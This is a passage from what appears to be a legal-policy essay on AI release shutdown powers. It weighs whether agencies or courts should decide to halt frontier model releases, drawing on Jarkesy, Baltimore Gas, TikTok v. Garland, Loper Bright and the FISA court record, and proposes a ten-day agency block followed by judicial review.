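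The AI Kill Switch Act is open to a similar challenge. After a hearing inside the department, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defies a shutdown order. The government could reply that no court two centuries ago heard a claim resembling this one. In *Atlas Roofing v. OSHRC* (1977), the Court allowed officials to impose fines for unsafe workplaces without a jury, and *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this uncertainty because the Attorney General would have to sue in court to collect its penalties of up to $10 million a day. However, the company couldn't use that lawsuit to reargue whether a final order was valid.

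*Jarkesy* shouldn't prevent a department from ordering a halt to a release. Such an order resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without juries. The case therefore supports sending fines to court but not taking the release decision away from a department.

#### How far judges defer

Judges who review an agency's technical predictions usually accept them. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant environmental effect. The Court wrote that judges reviewing such a scientific prediction should generally be "at [their] most deferential". Judges also give weight to officials' views on national security, as the Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) when it upheld a law that barred the app from the US market unless its Chinese owner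 sold it.

Courts do not always defer to the executive, even in security cases. In 2021 a judge in the Washington district court suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied heavily on Xiaomi's investments in AI and fast mobile networks and on an award the Chinese state had given its founder. The judge thought this fell well short of showing a military connection. Developers would challenge final orders under the FRONTIER Act in the same court. Courts also have less reason to defer when an executive has overruled the experts whose knowledge would justify deference, as Sebelius did with Plan B. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a Secretary's reading of "imminent" would carry less weight than his testers' measurements.

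A judge who makes the initial decision has more freedom than one who reviews an agency's decision. She can weigh the evidence herself, question the evaluator and appoint her own technical expert. She may still defer in practice if the government brings secret evidence and nobody challenges it. Between 1979 and 2012, the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. This was partly because the government prepared carefully and often revised weak applications before a ruling, but the judges also normally heard only the government's side. In an AI case, the developer would need lawyers and experts with security clearances who could see the evidence and challenge it.

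### Dividing the decision by time

A department can act within hours, while a judge is better placed to resist the department. Congress could use both by letting the Commerce Secretary block a model for ten days on a written preliminary finding and requiring a court order for anything longer. The ten-day limit would have to include any further orders based on the same facts, or the Secretary could keep renewing the block. Under this rule, Lutnick would have had to go to court by 22 June, eight days before he withdrew his order.

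A ten-day delay might be too short to collect evidence that a model is dangerous. A judge could extend the delay while tests continued, as long as the government identified the tests and gave a date for the results. The court shouldn't be overloaded, because only a few companies release frontier models and most releases would never reach it.

If the statute only prohibits "unsafe" models, each ruling would set policy, and critics would be right to object that judges shouldn't decide how much danger the country accepts. If the statute defines a threshold, Congress makes most of that choice when it writes the number, and it can change the number for later models if it dislikes the results.
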